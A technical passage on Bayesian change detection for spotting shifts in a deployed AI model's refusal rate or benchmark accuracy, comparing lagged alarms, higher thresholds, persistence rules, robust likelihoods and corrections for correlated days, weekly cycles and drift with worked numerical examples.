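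A lagged rule bases its alarm on the probability that the change had happened by day t−ℓ, given the data up to day t. This probability uses the same data as p_t, so the lagged rule is one of those that Shiryaev's rule is proved to match or beat. The lagged probability cannot exceed p_t, because a change that had happened by day t−ℓ has also happened by day t. At the same threshold, the lagged alarm therefore never comes before the alarm based on p_t.

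When the alarm goes off, the probability that it is false is 1 − p_t, so a threshold of 1 − α on p_t keeps the overall probability of a false alarm at or below α.

### A bad day and a real shift

The panel of 100 prompts meets these conditions if the refusal rate changes once, from a known 4% to a known 10%. The hazard in this section is 0.01 per day, written ρ as in the literature on quickest detection. (It has nothing to do with the ρ in Lember's bound.) The update is easiest to calculate in odds, p_t/(1 − p_t):

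odds today = (odds yesterday + ρ) / (1 − ρ) × L(x).

L(x) is the likelihood ratio for a count of x refusals. It is about 204 for 12 refusals, 29 for 10 and 0.08 for 4. The fraction accounts for the possibility that a change has happened since yesterday. After a long run of days with 4 refusals, the odds settle at about 0.0009.

If Tuesday then has 12 refusals, the odds rise to about 2.2, a probability of 0.69. If Wednesday has 4, the probability falls to 0.15. The table compares this bad day with a real shift to 10 refusals a day. The lagged rows give the probability that the change had happened by the previous day.

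| Counts | Probability | Tuesday | Wednesday | Thursday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 4, 4 | Current | 0.69 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| | One-day lag | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| 10, 10, 10 | Current | 0.24 | 0.90 | 0.996 |
| | One-day lag | 0.02 | 0.88 | 0.995 |

(The first figure for the genuine shift was 0.22 when the example assumed that the panel was certainly normal on Monday. Here there is a small chance that it had already changed.)

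With a threshold of 0.5, the current probability raises a false alarm on the bad Tuesday. A one-day lag prevents the false alarm and still detects the genuine shift on Wednesday. Raising the threshold on the current probability to 0.75 does the same, so these two weeks give no reason to prefer either remedy.

The lagged rule and the higher threshold give different results at some other counts. If the bad day has 13 refusals instead of 12, the current probability reaches 0.86 and sets off the alarm even at a threshold of 0.75, while the lagged probability rises only to 0.32 after a normal Wednesday, so the lag is better. With 14 refusals, both rules raise a false alarm, because the lagged probability is still 0.56 on Wednesday. The higher threshold is better when an unchanged model has two moderately bad days in a row. Counts of 10 and then 8 bring the current probability to 0.57 and the lagged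 one to 0.55, so only the lagged rule raises a false alarm.

The higher threshold also allows a faster response to a large update. After the change, the panel has a 20% chance of 13 or more refusals on the first day, enough for an alarm that day. The lagged rule can't respond that soon, because on Tuesday it uses the probability that the change had happened by Monday. After a run of normal days, that probability can't exceed 8%, even if the model refuses all 100 prompts.

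The next table shows each rule's average performance on the invented panel, with all these cases weighted by how often they occur. The averages are computed numerically, assuming independent days and binomial counts.

| Alarm rule | Average run length to false alarm | Average detection delay |
|---|---|---|
| Current probability of at least 0.5 | about 490 days | 1.0 days |
| One-day-lagged probability of at least 0.5 | about 790 days | 1.4 days |
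| Current probability of at least 0.75 | about 1,300 days | 1.3 days |

The higher threshold gives fewer false alarms and a shorter delay than the lag, and it requires changing one number in the software. The lag reduces false alarms by more than a third and adds less than half a day of delay, so it seems worth having if only the first two rows are compared.

The third row also shows that the guarantee of 1 − α is conservative. Under the guarantee, up to 25% of alarms could be false at a threshold of 0.75, but the calculated share is about 7% if the model really changes about once every 100 days. The share is lower because the probability usually jumps well past the threshold instead of landing on it.

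### How long detection has to take

For small α, the average delay of Shiryaev's rule is approximately

|log α| / (D + |log(1 − ρ)|).

α is the permitted probability that the alarm comes before the change, and ρ is the hazard per observation. D is the average log-likelihood ratio of an observation made after the change, also called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and all logarithms are natural. The formula divides the evidence an alarm requires by the evidence that arrives each day. The required evidence is odds of about 1/α, or |log α| on the log scale. Each observation adds D on average, and the prior adds |log(1 − ρ)| because a change is more likely to have happened as time passes.

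For a daily count of refusals among n prompts, with rates of p₀ before the change and p₁ after it,

D = n × [p₁ log(p₁/p₀) + (1 − p₁) log((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))].

For a score with normally distributed noise, D = δ²/(2σ²), where δ is the size of the shift and σ is the standard deviation of the daily score. The last two rows of the table use a σ of about 4 points, estimated from NinjaHawk's comparison of ten-day windows.

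| Metric and shift | D per day | Approximate delay at α = 0.001, ρ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal panel, 4% to 10% | 3.35 | 2 days |
| Refusal panel, 4% to 5% | 0.12 | 53 days |
| LiveNerf accuracy, drop of 10 points | 3.09 | 2 days |
| LiveNerf accuracy, drop of 3 points | 0.28 | 24 days |

D grows roughly with the square of the shift, so a shift one-sixth as large takes about 26 times as long to detect on the panel. For the small shifts, lowering the prior hazard from 1 in 100 to 1 in 420 increases the delays from 53 and 24 days to 56 and 25 days.

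These figures are optimistic. Veeravalli and Banerjee warn that the formula may be inaccurate unless α is very small. They simulated a shift of one standard deviation with a hazard of 0.01, at five false-alarm probabilities from 12% down to about 6 in a million. The formula's delays were 2.8 to 3.9 observations shorter than the simulated ones. At the strictest setting, the formula gives 23.7 observations and the simulation 27.6, which is close enough for planning. At the loosest, the formula gives 4.1 and the simulation 6.9.

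Much of the shortfall comes from the prior odds against a change, which the formula leaves out because their effect becomes negligible as α approaches zero. *Asymptotic Bayesian Theory of Quickest Change Detection for Hidden Markov Models* (2016) makes the requirement explicit for a prior that flattens as α shrinks. In its simplest form, the average of |log π_k|, where π_k is the prior probability of a change on day k, must become negligible next to |log α|. For a geometric prior, *On Asymptotic Optimality in Sequential Changepoint Detection* (2015) gives this average as

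|log ρ| + (1 − ρ)|log(1 − ρ)|/ρ.

With ρ = 0.01 it is 5.6, while |log 0.001| is 6.9, so the panel is far from the conditions under which the formula is exact. If every day after the update had exactly 10 refusals, the current probability would pass 0.999 on the fourth day, a delay of three days instead of two.

The table still helps to show that a lag of ℓ days acts more like a minimum delay than an extra ℓ days on every delay. The current and lagged probabilities differ only by the probability that the change came within the last ℓ days. For a shift from 4% to 5%, an alarm takes weeks of evidence, which by then points to a change well before the last three days, so a three-day lag would add less than a day. For a shift from 4% to 10%, the same lag delays an alarm that could have come after one or two days. The lag therefore adds the most delay for large shifts, where the response is usually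 most urgent and the current probability is already convincing.

### Repeated changes and unknown rates

A deployed model changes more than once, so Shiryaev's first condition fails. The operator can easily restore it by restarting the monitor after each alarm, with the new behaviour as the baseline, so that each stretch between alarms is a separate problem with one change. The result then applies to each stretch, as long as the gaps between changes are geometrically distributed and no second change arrives before the alarm.

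An operator who keeps the full run-length posterior needs to compare the threshold with the probability that the current run began after the baseline was last confirmed, which is the equivalent of p_t. This probability is the sum over all run lengths shorter than the time since that confirmation, not the single cell for a change exactly ℓ days ago.

When the refusal rates are unknown, the Bayesian calculation still gives a probability of a change, by averaging over the possible new rates, but the best decision no longer depends on that probability alone. Suppose two operators both calculate a 0.7 probability of a change, but the first suspects a rise to 10% and the second a rise to 5%. The first has more reason to wait, because tomorrow's count will probably show whether the rate has risen. The second operator's count will provide almost no evidence either way, so the same threshold cannot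 be exactly right for both.

Veeravalli and Banerjee describe results for data that are not independent, in which a threshold on p_t is asymptotically optimal for detecting a single change if the average log-likelihood ratio converges to a constant quickly enough after the change. The threshold then minimises the average delay and the averages of its square and higher powers, which limits very long delays. *Asymptotic Bayesian Theory of Quickest Change Detection for Hidden Markov Models* proves the same for observations that depend on an unseen state. These results apply as α approaches zero, so some lagged rule could still have a small advantage at the false-alarm rates that operators choose.

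Changing how delay is penalized doesn't give a general reason to wait either. Halme and Koivunen report that under some conditions Shiryaev's rule is also optimal when the penalty for a false alarm depends on how early it is. For harm that compounds, they describe a result by Poor in which the penalty is multiplied by β with each day of delay. The best rule there is a modified CUSUM, a detector that accumulates log-likelihood ratios. The modification adds log β to the evidence every day, which brings the alarm forward if β is above 1.

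Whatever the model and the loss function, the best rule based on all the data is at least as good as the best lagged rule, because the operator can calculate the lagged estimate from the data available today. The simple threshold on p_t can fail outside Shiryaev's conditions. The most likely reason is a wrong model of ordinary days, such as one that gives almost no probability to an extreme outlier.

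### Persistence rules

Most operators who want fewer false alarms wait to see whether a bad reading lasts, rather than using a backward pass. A single bad reading can occur even when nothing has changed. In *LLM regression testing*, Arnob (2026) ran one unchanged model ten times on the same 150 mathematics problems, and accuracy ranged from 81.3% to 86.0%. In 22% of the pairs of runs, the scores differed by at least 3 points.

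Suppose these had been daily runs, and the operator raised an alarm whenever accuracy fell by at least 3 points from the previous day. The alarm would have gone off twice in nine comparisons, when accuracy fell from 85.3% to 81.3% and later from 86.0% to 82.7%. If the operator had waited for one more run and required it also to be at least 3 points below the level before the drop, neither alarm would have gone off, because the next scores were 83.3% and 85.3%. Ten runs of an unchanged model are too few to establish a false-alarm rate, and they can't show how long the extra run would delay a real alarm. Arnob also found that a paired test, which compares two runs problem by problem and requires no waiting, flagged none of the pairs.

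Industrial alarm systems use the same idea in the form of a delay timer, which sounds the alarm only after a reading has stayed beyond its limit for m samples in a row. If an unchanged process exceeds the limit with probability q on each independent sample, the average run length to false alarm is

(1 − q^m) / ((1 − q) × q^m).

Run rules on control charts are more flexible. Shewhart's original control chart, designed for factories, raises an alarm only when the latest measurement falls outside its limits. A run rule also raises an alarm for patterns across recent measurements, such as two of the last three falling beyond a narrower limit. The next table shows both kinds of rule applied to the refusal panel.

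| Rule for the daily count | Average run length to false alarm | Average detection delay |
|---|---|---|
| 11 or more on one day | about 450 days | 1.4 days |
| 8 or more on two days in a row | about 460 days | 1.8 days |
| 12 or more on one day | about 1,500 days | 2.4 days |
| 9 or more on two of the last three days | about 1,450 days | 2.1 days |

Whether a delay timer speeds up detection depends on how rare false alarms have to be. If one every 15 months is acceptable, the timer is slower than a simple limit on one day's count. If the operator can accept only one every four years, the one-day limit has to be so high that the counts on most days after the update fall below it, and the timer is faster.

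The posterior probability is better than either. A threshold of 0.5 gives about as few false alarms as the first two rules, with a delay of 1.0 days. A threshold of 0.75 gives slightly more false alarms than the last two, with a delay of 1.3 days. The count rules lose information by reducing each day to a yes or no, so a count of 8 has the same effect as a count of 20. Their advantage is that they need no model of the new refusal rate, whereas the posterior in this comparison is calculated using its exact value.

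Adding a persistence rule to the posterior is harder to justify, because the posterior already combines the evidence from successive days. In the genuine shift, the current probability was 0.24 on Tuesday, 0.90 on Wednesday and 0.996 on Thursday. A rule that requires at least 0.5 on two consecutive days raises the alarm on Thursday, a day later than either the one-day lag or the threshold of 0.75. The lag is more efficient because it weighs Tuesday's and Wednesday's counts together and doesn't require each day to pass a threshold separately.

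AI Stupid Level requires a signal to persist before raising an alarm for only some of its series. Its detector adds up how far each day's median score falls below the running average. For coding and reasoning, the alarm goes off as soon as the total reaches 0.30. For tool use, the total must reach 0.50 and stay there for three consecutive daily runs, which adds at least two days to the delay. AI Stupid Level chose its thresholds by trying different values on past scores. On 8 November 2026, none of its 75 detectors was signalling a change, which could mean either that the models were steady or that the detectors were not sensitive enough.

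Averaging over a fixed window also delays the response. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a production system that estimates how common prohibited content is, using a language model to label samples. It smooths the daily estimates with a seven-day moving average before alerting. If daily errors are independent with standard deviation σ, the smallest step change that a comparison of two separate weeks can reliably detect is approximately

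(z₁₋α/₂ + z₁₋β) × √(2/7) × σ.

The z values come from the normal distribution, α here is the significance level of the test, and 1 − β is the probability of detecting the change. With a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detection, the result is about 1.5σ, which is 6 points for LiveNerf and about 3 refusals for the panel.

After a shift from 4 refusals a day to 10, the seven-day moving average rises by about 0.9 a day. Its total rise exceeds 3 on the fourth day, a delay of three days. The average weights all seven days equally, so for most of the first week it mixes counts from before the shift with counts from after it. The run-length method avoids this by considering every possible starting date for the new rate.

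Changepoint software often has a cooldown setting, which limits repeated alerts but, unlike a persistence rule, does not confirm the first one. *Online Detectors*, from the open-source package changepoint-doctor, defines the cooldown as the minimum number of steps between consecutive alerts. An example in the package's documentation, *Online Algorithms*, sets an alert threshold of 0.35, a cooldown of 5 steps and a minimum run length of 10, which suppresses alerts just after the detector starts. With these settings, the bad Tuesday, with a probability of 0.69, would set off the alarm immediately. If a real update then arrived on Wednesday, the cooldown would suppress any alert about it until Sunday. An operator who wants fewer false alarms should raise the threshold and keep the cooldown short.

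### Acting first and confirming later

The comparisons so far have assumed that an alarm leads to one response. In practice, the possible responses differ greatly in the effort and disruption they involve. Xie lists recalibration, fallback to another system, auditing, human review and suspension of a feature. Sending new requests to another model for a day involves little of either and is easy to undo, while suspending a feature or asking a team to investigate involves much more. The two kinds of response need not wait for the same evidence.

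The operator can use the current probability for the cheap responses. Suppose that a precaution costs b per day and prevents harm worth c per day if the model has changed. It is worth taking whenever

p_t > b/c.

Shiryaev's problem is more complicated than this because its alarm is final. Here the operator can decide again each day, as long as switching costs nothing and the panel keeps running on the suspect model. If the precaution costs $20 a day and prevents $100 of harm, the threshold is 0.2. In the genuine shift, the current probability reaches 0.24 on Tuesday, so the precaution begins on the first day of the shift. It also begins on the bad Tuesday, then ends on Wednesday when the probability falls to 0.15. For an unchanged model, the probability would exceed 0.2 on about four days a year, so the precaution would cost about $80 a year.

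The operator can also run the panel again. If a rerun on the afternoon of the bad Tuesday gives 4 refusals, the probability falls from 0.69 to 0.15 that same day, which matches the result of waiting for a normal Wednesday to two decimal places. The rerun takes 100 more queries but avoids a day's delay. The two options are equivalent only if the counts are independent. If the refusals came from a temporary fault on the provider's servers that lasts for hours, the fault may also affect the rerun but probably not Wednesday's panel, so waiting has an advantage in that case.

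In the second stage, the operator decides on responses that take substantial time or money. They need to know whether the change was real, when it happened and how large it is, and a few more days of data help with all three. After two more days with 10 refusals each, the probability that the change had happened by Tuesday is 96%, and the probability that it happened on Tuesday itself is 89%. With a Beta(1,9) prior for the new refusal rate, one day of 10 refusals gives an estimate of 10% with a standard deviation of 2.8 percentage points, and three such days reduce the standard deviation to 1.7 points. The operator uses the date to choose which requests to audit and which release notes to read, and the size to judge whether the change matters enough to investigate. Fixed-lag smoothing suits this stage, although the latest run-length posterior gives nearly the same answers unless a second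 change has followed the first.

AI Stupid Level combines a fast detector with slower ones in a similar way. Every hour, it gives each model two attempts at each of two fixed test prompts and compares scores from the last 6 and 24 hours with those from the previous week. It opens an incident if the score falls by at least 12 points and the difference is significant at the 1% level. In a test that inserted a fall from 100 to 50 into past data 22 times, the fast detector found every fall, with a median delay of four hours. Because a fall that large is close to a total collapse, the test gives little evidence of how well the detector catches subtler changes, which are left to the slower daily detectors.

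The service's response to an alarm is also reversible. For new requests, its router ranks a model with an open alarm below every model without one. It doesn't remove the model or move conversations already under way. The slower detectors trigger the same response as the fast one, so they extend its coverage to gradual declines instead of confirming its alarms. An operator who wanted confirmation would have to add a separate decision after the rerouting.

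### A cost formula for the lag

For a monitor with a single alarm, the average cost per day is approximately

C = ρ × c × d + F × f,

where c is the cost of each day of undetected change, d the average detection delay, F the cost of a false alarm and f the number of false alarms per day. Both d and f depend on the lag and on the threshold. The formula assumes that changes are rare, so that the monitor spends most of its time in an unchanged regime.

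Suppose an undetected change costs $100 a day and a false alarm costs $2,000 to investigate. With the earlier figures for the panel, a threshold of 0.5 on the current probability costs $5.10 a day. Adding a one-day lag at the same threshold reduces this to $3.90, while raising the threshold to 0.75 with no lag reduces it to $2.80. An operator who varied only the lag would choose the one-day lag and save $1.20 a day, but miss the $2.30 saving from the higher threshold. The formula is therefore safe to use only if the operator searches over thresholds as well as lags. Under Shiryaev's conditions, the best choice is always a lag of zero.

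A lag greater than zero makes sense for the second stage, because the precaution has already limited the harm and waiting has become cheap. Suppose the first alarm leaves a probability p that the model has changed. The operator keeps the precaution in place for ℓ more days, at b per day, then gives a verdict. A wrong verdict costs F. For known rates, a standard bound puts the probability of a wrong verdict at no more than √(p(1 − p)) × η^ℓ, where η is the overlap between one day's counts before and after the change, 0.48 for the panel. The expected cost is then at most

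C(ℓ) = b × ℓ + F × √(p(1 − p)) × η^ℓ.

This is smallest when

ℓ = log[F × √(p(1 − p)) × |log η| / b] / |log η|.

With p = 0.5, F = $2,000 and b = $20, the calculated lag is about five days. The best lag is probably nearer four, because the bound overstates the risk of error. After one extra count, for example, the true probability of a wrong verdict is 11%, while the bound gives 24%.

The formula also shows when waiting gains little. For a shift from 4% to 5%, η is 0.97 because the daily counts before and after the change are almost indistinguishable. The best lag rises to about 13 days, but it reduces the bound on the expected cost by only 6%, from $1,000 to $944. Adding prompts works better here than adding days. A panel ten times as large collects as much evidence in one day as the original would in ten, and at a few cents per prompt it would cost less than the potential error.

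## When the data break the model's assumptions

Shiryaev's rule is optimal only when the operator knows how the counts are distributed. The panel's model allows only for ordinary days at a 4% refusal rate and ordinary days at 10%, so it doesn't account for temporary faults. For example, a provider's safety filter might misfire one Tuesday, causing 20 refusals on the panel, and work normally again from Wednesday.

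A count of 20 or more refusals occurs on about 0.2% of days at the 10% rate and on about three days in a billion at the 4% rate. Neither rate fits a count of 20 well, but the calculation only compares the two, and 20 refusals are about 520,000 times as probable at the higher rate.

| | Tuesday | Wednesday | Thursday | Friday | Saturday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 20 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
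| Probability of a change | 0.9998 | 0.998 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.19 |

After the earlier bad day of 12 refusals, a single normal day brought the probability below 0.5. Here it takes four normal days. The lagged probability that the change had happened by Tuesday is almost the same each day, so with a threshold of 0.5, a three-day lag still raises a false alarm on Friday, while a four-day lag avoids it. But if the model really shifts to 10 refusals a day on Tuesday, the four-day lag delays the alarm from Wednesday to Saturday.

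### How long the lag has to be

On the log scale, the lag has to outlast a fixed debt. The 20 refusals leave log-odds of about 8.7 in favour of a change, and a threshold of 0.5 corresponds to log-odds of zero. Each normal day then subtracts, on average,

D₀ = n × [p₀ log(p₀/p₁) + (1 − p₀) log((1 − p₀)/(1 − p₁))],

which is about 2.5 for the panel. This is the evidence against a change that an unchanged model supplies each day. The lag needed is therefore roughly

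ℓ ≈ (log-odds after the outlier − log-odds of the threshold) / D₀.

For 20 refusals, this gives 8.7/2.5, or about 3.4 days, which rounds up to four.

The rule holds for days with exactly 4 refusals, but real counts vary. With binomial variation, the probability falls below 0.5 within four normal days in only about two out of three cases. The operator needs a lag of seven days to be 95% sure that it has fallen below 0.5.

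There is also no fixed cap on the evidence that later normal days must offset after one bad day. Each additional refusal on the bad day adds almost 1 to the log-odds of a change, so 30 refusals require a lag of eight days. If the filter blocked all 100 prompts for a day, the lag would have to be 35 days. Monitors designed to detect small shifts need longer lags because each normal day provides little evidence about whether the model has changed. In a monitor designed to detect a rise from 4% to 5%, a normal day lowers the log-odds by only about 0.1, and the same 20 refusals require a lag of about 13 days.

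### Limiting what one day can do

The alternative is to repair the likelihood, so that no single count can create such a debt. The simplest repair adds the missing explanation. Suppose that every day has a 1% chance of a fault, and that all counts from 0 to 100 are equally likely on a faulty day. The probability of x refusals at either rate becomes

0.99 × (binomial probability of x) + 0.01/101.

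If the refusal rate is still 4%, a fault is now by far the best explanation of 20 refusals. The count is only 13 times as probable at the higher rate as at 4%, so the probability of a change on Tuesday, calculated without any lag, is 0.12 instead of 0.9998.

Knoblauch, Jewson and Damoulas (2018), in *Doubly Robust Bayesian Inference for Non-Stationary Streaming Data with β-Divergences*, limit the influence of an outlier without describing where outliers come from. In the ordinary calculation, an observation with probability f(x) contributes log f(x), which falls without limit as f(x) approaches zero. They replace it with

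f(x)^β / β − (1/(1 + β)) × Σ_z f(z)^(1+β),

with an integral in place of the sum for continuous data. The first term can't fall below zero, and the second doesn't depend on x. A count that is nearly impossible under both rates therefore adds almost no evidence either way. As β approaches zero, the ordinary method returns. Knoblauch and colleagues apply the same idea to the estimate of each regime's parameters, which is why they call the method doubly robust.

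The next table shows the results of applying both repairs to the panel. Each entry is how much evidence one day's count provides for a change, on the log scale.

| Refusals | Ordinary likelihood | With a 1% chance of a fault | β = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −2.5 | −2.5 | −1.6 |
| 10 | 3.4 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| 14 | 7.3 | 5.9 | 2.9 |
| 20 | 13.2 | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| 30 | 23.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 |

In both repaired versions, the evidence peaks at around 14 refusals and then declines. The fault model barely changes the evidence from ordinary days, so the probability of a change still reaches 0.90 on the second day of a genuine shift to 10 refusals. But a single bad day of 14 refusals raises the probability to 0.81, because a 10% refusal rate explains that count well. A threshold of 0.85 would prevent any single day from raising an alarm. With β = 0.15, no single day can raise the probability above about 0.2,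 but the evidence from ordinary days also shrinks, so the probability passes 0.5 on Thursday instead of Wednesday in the genuine shift.

### Why heavy tails may not be enough

A more familiar remedy is a likelihood with heavy tails, such as Student's t distribution, which makes extreme values less surprising. *Bernstein Polynomial Processes for Continuous Time Change Detection* (2025) recommends it because a distant outlier can otherwise look like two changepoints, one just before it and one just after. The paper gives each observation its own random variance, which produces the t distribution and keeps the calculations simple.

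Knoblauch and colleagues argue that modelling the errors with a heavy-tailed distribution barely helps. The alarm depends on how probable the outlier is under a new regime compared with the existing one, and heavier tails raise both probabilities. In their numerical examples, the changepoints found with t-distributed errors closely resembled those found with normal errors. Yiu, Sánchez-Betancourt and colleagues (2026), in *Doubly Outlier-Robust Online Infinite Hidden Markov Model*, also found that heavy-tailed predictions did not prevent outliers from creating false regimes.

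The disagreement probably depends on whether the scale of the noise is known. Suppose a score has noise of scale 1, and a new regime's mean could lie anywhere within about 10 units of the old one. A reading 8 units away is about 6 trillion times as probable under a new regime if the noise is normal, but only about 39 times if it follows a t distribution with three degrees of freedom. With a hazard of 1/100, the factor of 39 gives a changepoint probability of 0.28, which wouldn't trigger an alarm at a threshold of 0.5, so heavy tails help in this case. In the tests that went badly, each regime also had an unknown variance, so a new regime could explain an extreme reading by being noisier. An operator who has measured the noise in trial weeks can fix its scale and avoid much of this problem.

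Yiu and colleagues prove a related result for a hidden Markov model that can create new regimes and return to old ones. As an outlier becomes more extreme, the probability that a new regime has begun still approaches 1, even if the outlier's effect on the estimated parameters is reduced. They solve this by requiring all observations in a batch to belong to the same regime, deciding on that regime only once per batch, and giving surprising observations less weight. This is the closest published method to a fixed lag, because it also waits for later data before accepting a change.

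### What robustness costs in published tests

Three groups have measured both false alarms and delay. *Robust and Scalable Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Altamirano, Briol and Knoblauch, 2023) fits each regime by matching the slope of the log density instead of the density itself, and gives extreme values less weight. For many common distributions this gives exact formulas, which make the method more than ten times as fast as the β version. *Monitoring Deforestation Using Multivariate Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection with Outliers* (Wendelberger, Gray and colleagues, 2021) runs the ordinary method until that method flags a possible change. It then calculates the probability that each of the last 20 observations was an outlier, and removes any whose probability exceeds 90%.

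| Simulated test | False alarms, ordinary → robust | Delay in observations, ordinary → robust |
|---|---|---|
| Altamirano and colleagues | 40% → 9% of alarms | 1.1 → 1.6 |
| Yiu and colleagues | 45% → 4% of alarms | 0.2 → 3.4 |
| Wendelberger and colleagues, own method | 0.9–1.0 → 0.02–0.3 per series | 3.1–5.6 → 3.1–5.3 |
| Wendelberger and colleagues, β version | 1.1–1.8 → 0.2–0.5 per series | 1.3–2.9 → 20–34 |

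All the robust methods greatly reduce false alarms, but their delays differ by an order of magnitude. Altamirano and colleagues write that their method adds no delay, although their average delay rises by 0.6 observations. That difference is about one standard error with only ten simulated streams, so it's unclear from this test whether the method adds delay. They also set one of the method's constants using the complete data set, which a live monitor doesn't have. Their method requires a differentiable density, so it suits a judge's continuous scores better than refusal counts.

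The long delays of the β version are partly due to its settings, since Wendelberger and colleagues ran it at default values and say that tuning might help. But when they doubled the size of the shift, the average delay rose from about 20 observations to about 34. This is consistent with the method treating the new regime's data as outliers, because a larger shift should otherwise be easier to detect.

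The panel can fail in the same way. Suppose the fault model fixes the new rate at exactly 10%, but the deployed model starts refusing 30 prompts every day. Each day's count then looks like another fault and adds no evidence of a change. The probability of a change rises only through the hazard and takes 69 days to reach 0.5. Treating the new rate as uncertain fixes this. With a Beta(1,9) prior and a panel that was certainly normal on Monday, the probability is 0.36 on Tuesday and 0.997 on Wednesday, because a second day of 30 refusals is what we would expect if the rate had changed on Tuesday.

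On real data the benefits look larger, but they are harder to verify. Knoblauch and colleagues kept the outliers that Adams and MacKay had removed from the well-drilling measurements. The ordinary method's most probable run length fell to zero 145 times, and more than 90% of those drops were false discoveries. The robust version made no false discoveries. When the ordinary method was instead used to find the most probable set of changepoints, its false discoveries fell to eight outliers, so much of the improvement was available without a robust likelihood. On 114 satellite series of forest in Myanmar, removing outliers cut false alarms from 0.65 to 0.32 per series, but the share of real clearings detected fell from 95% to 87%.

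Some delay is unavoidable if faults can imitate a change. Suppose that faults strike independently with probability ε per day. Even if nothing has changed, they produce k strange days in a row with probability ε^k, so keeping the probability of a false alarm below α requires waiting about log(1/α)/log(1/ε) days. For α = 0.001, that is 1.5 days if ε = 1% and 3 days if ε = 10%. In *Online change point detection under heavy-tailedness and contamination*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove a lower bound on the delay that has almost the same form, up to a constant, and holds however large the shift is. In their simulations with 10% contamination, the delay stopped shrinking once the shift was well above the noise. They also prove that contamination can make a small enough shift permanently undetectable, although in their simulation with moderately heavy-tailed noise this affected only shifts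 of up to about 3% of a standard deviation.

### Faults that last for several days

The calculation with ε^k assumes that faults occur independently from day to day. But a broken refusal classifier might stay broken from Tuesday until someone repairs it on Friday. If it adds enough false refusals to bring the count to 10 a day for those three days, the counts are identical to those after a real update, and neither robust likelihood can distinguish the two cases.

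A short lag helps little. With a four-day lag and a threshold of 0.5, on Saturday the monitor reports a 0.62 probability of a change and raises a false alarm, even though Friday and Saturday were normal. Each faulty day adds about 3.4 to the log-odds of a change and each normal day removes only 2.5, so the lag has to cover the faulty days and a larger number of normal days after them.

| Length of fault at 10 refusals a day | Lag needed at a threshold of 0.5 |
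|---|---|
| 3 days | 5 days |
| 5 days | 9 days |
| 7 days | 14 days |

Chen and Wu (2025), in *Bayesian online collective anomaly and change point detection in fine-grained time series*, model such faults explicitly. They define a collective anomaly as a run of abnormal observations after which the data return to their previous distribution. Their method tracks the latest anomaly and the latest changepoint together, with a separate hazard for the end of an anomaly. They simulated 1,000 series, each with six changepoints and an anomaly of one or four steps in every hundred. Of the changepoints their method reported, 94% were real, compared with 29% for the ordinary method. Both methods detected about 97% of the real changepoints.

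The method requires the maximum length of an anomaly as an input, which Chen and Wu set to the true value of four. It also raises an alert only after at least five observations from the new regime. Their reported average delay of 0.84 steps evidently excludes this wait. Some wait is unavoidable, because a four-step fault and a lasting change produce the same data until the fifth step. This is the strongest argument for using a lag. The operator can choose its length by deciding on the longest fault worth ignoring and waiting slightly longer than that.

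### Correlated days

Milder disturbances also carry over from one day to the next. Suppose half of any excess persists to the following day, so that the 20 refusals on Tuesday are followed by 12, 8, 6 and 5 before the count returns to 4. The ordinary calculation treats each of these counts as fresh evidence. The log-odds climb to 15.4 on Thursday, and the required lag grows from four days to ten.

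An autoregressive model corrects this by predicting each day's value partly from the day before:

x_t − μ = φ × (x_{t−1} − μ) + e_t,

where μ is the regime's mean, φ is the correlation between successive days and e_t is new noise. After the bad Tuesday, the model expects a high count on Wednesday, so that count adds little evidence. Knoblauch and colleagues build their robust method on regression models that can include such terms.

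The correction slows detection, because a lasting shift of size δ also becomes partly predictable. It appears in full on the first day, but on later days only (1 − φ)δ is unexpected. The variance of the new noise is (1 − φ²)σ², where σ is the standard deviation of the daily score. The daily evidence is therefore

(1 − φ)²δ² / [2(1 − φ²)σ²] = [(1 − φ)/(1 + φ)] × δ²/(2σ²).

If the correlation between consecutive days, φ, is 0.5, each day supplies a third as much evidence as an independent day would. The estimated time to detect a 3-point drop in LiveNerf's accuracy then rises from 24 days to about 67. If days are correlated, the 24-day estimate is not achievable at the stated false-alarm probability, because it counts the same evidence several times. An operator can estimate φ from the trial weeks, but 30 days of data give a standard error of about 0.18, so a moderate correlation is easy to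 miss.

### Weekly cycles and uneven samples

Tschisgale and Wulff's weekly cycle would cause regular false alarms. Suppose that the panel averages 4 refusals a day on weekdays and 8 at weekends. After a Saturday with 8, a Sunday with 10 raises the probability of a change to 0.61, and over a quarter of Sundays would have 10 or more. A two-day lag would suppress this alarm, because Monday's normal count would arrive before the decision, but it would also delay the detection of real changes.

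It is better to include the cycle in the model. Wendelberger and colleagues add sine and cosine terms with a period of one year, so that the expected value follows the seasons, and their method kept its low rate of false alarms on seasonal data. A daily monitor could use a period of seven days, or a separate rate for weekends. Their model estimates a new seasonal pattern for each regime, which takes data. If the cycle comes from server load, an update to the AI model probably won't change it, and all regimes can share one pattern.

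Uneven sample sizes need a different correction. If requests time out and only 25 prompts return a result, 3 refusals make a rate of 12%. On normal days, a rate at least that high occurs about one day in 13 with 25 prompts, but only about one in 1,500 with 100. A monitor that receives only the percentage treats both cases the same. The binomial calculation accounts for the difference if the operator enters the number of prompts that returned a result. Twelve refusals out of 100 are 204 times as probable after the update as before it, while 3 out of 25 are only 3.8 times as probable. This doesn't correct the problem if the prompts that time out are mostly the hard ones, because the remaining prompts are then a different panel.

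### Slow drift

A changepoint model assumes abrupt changes, so it cannot represent a gradual drift. Suppose the expected count starts at 4 and rises by 0.1 a day. With known rates of 4% and 10%, a count below about 6.6 is evidence against a change, so the model treats the drift as normal for almost four weeks. If the counts follow their expected values, the probability of a change passes 0.5 on day 33, when the count is 7.3. A lag only postpones this. When the rates are unknown, the run-length method approximates the drift as a series of constant rates, and the dates of the steps between them mean very little.

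Averaging can make an abrupt change look gradual. In a simulated series, Chen and Wu show that averaging every 5 or 10 observations does this to a sudden shift and almost removes a short anomaly. An operator with hourly data should therefore give the detector the hourly counts rather than a moving average, and include any daily cycle in the model.

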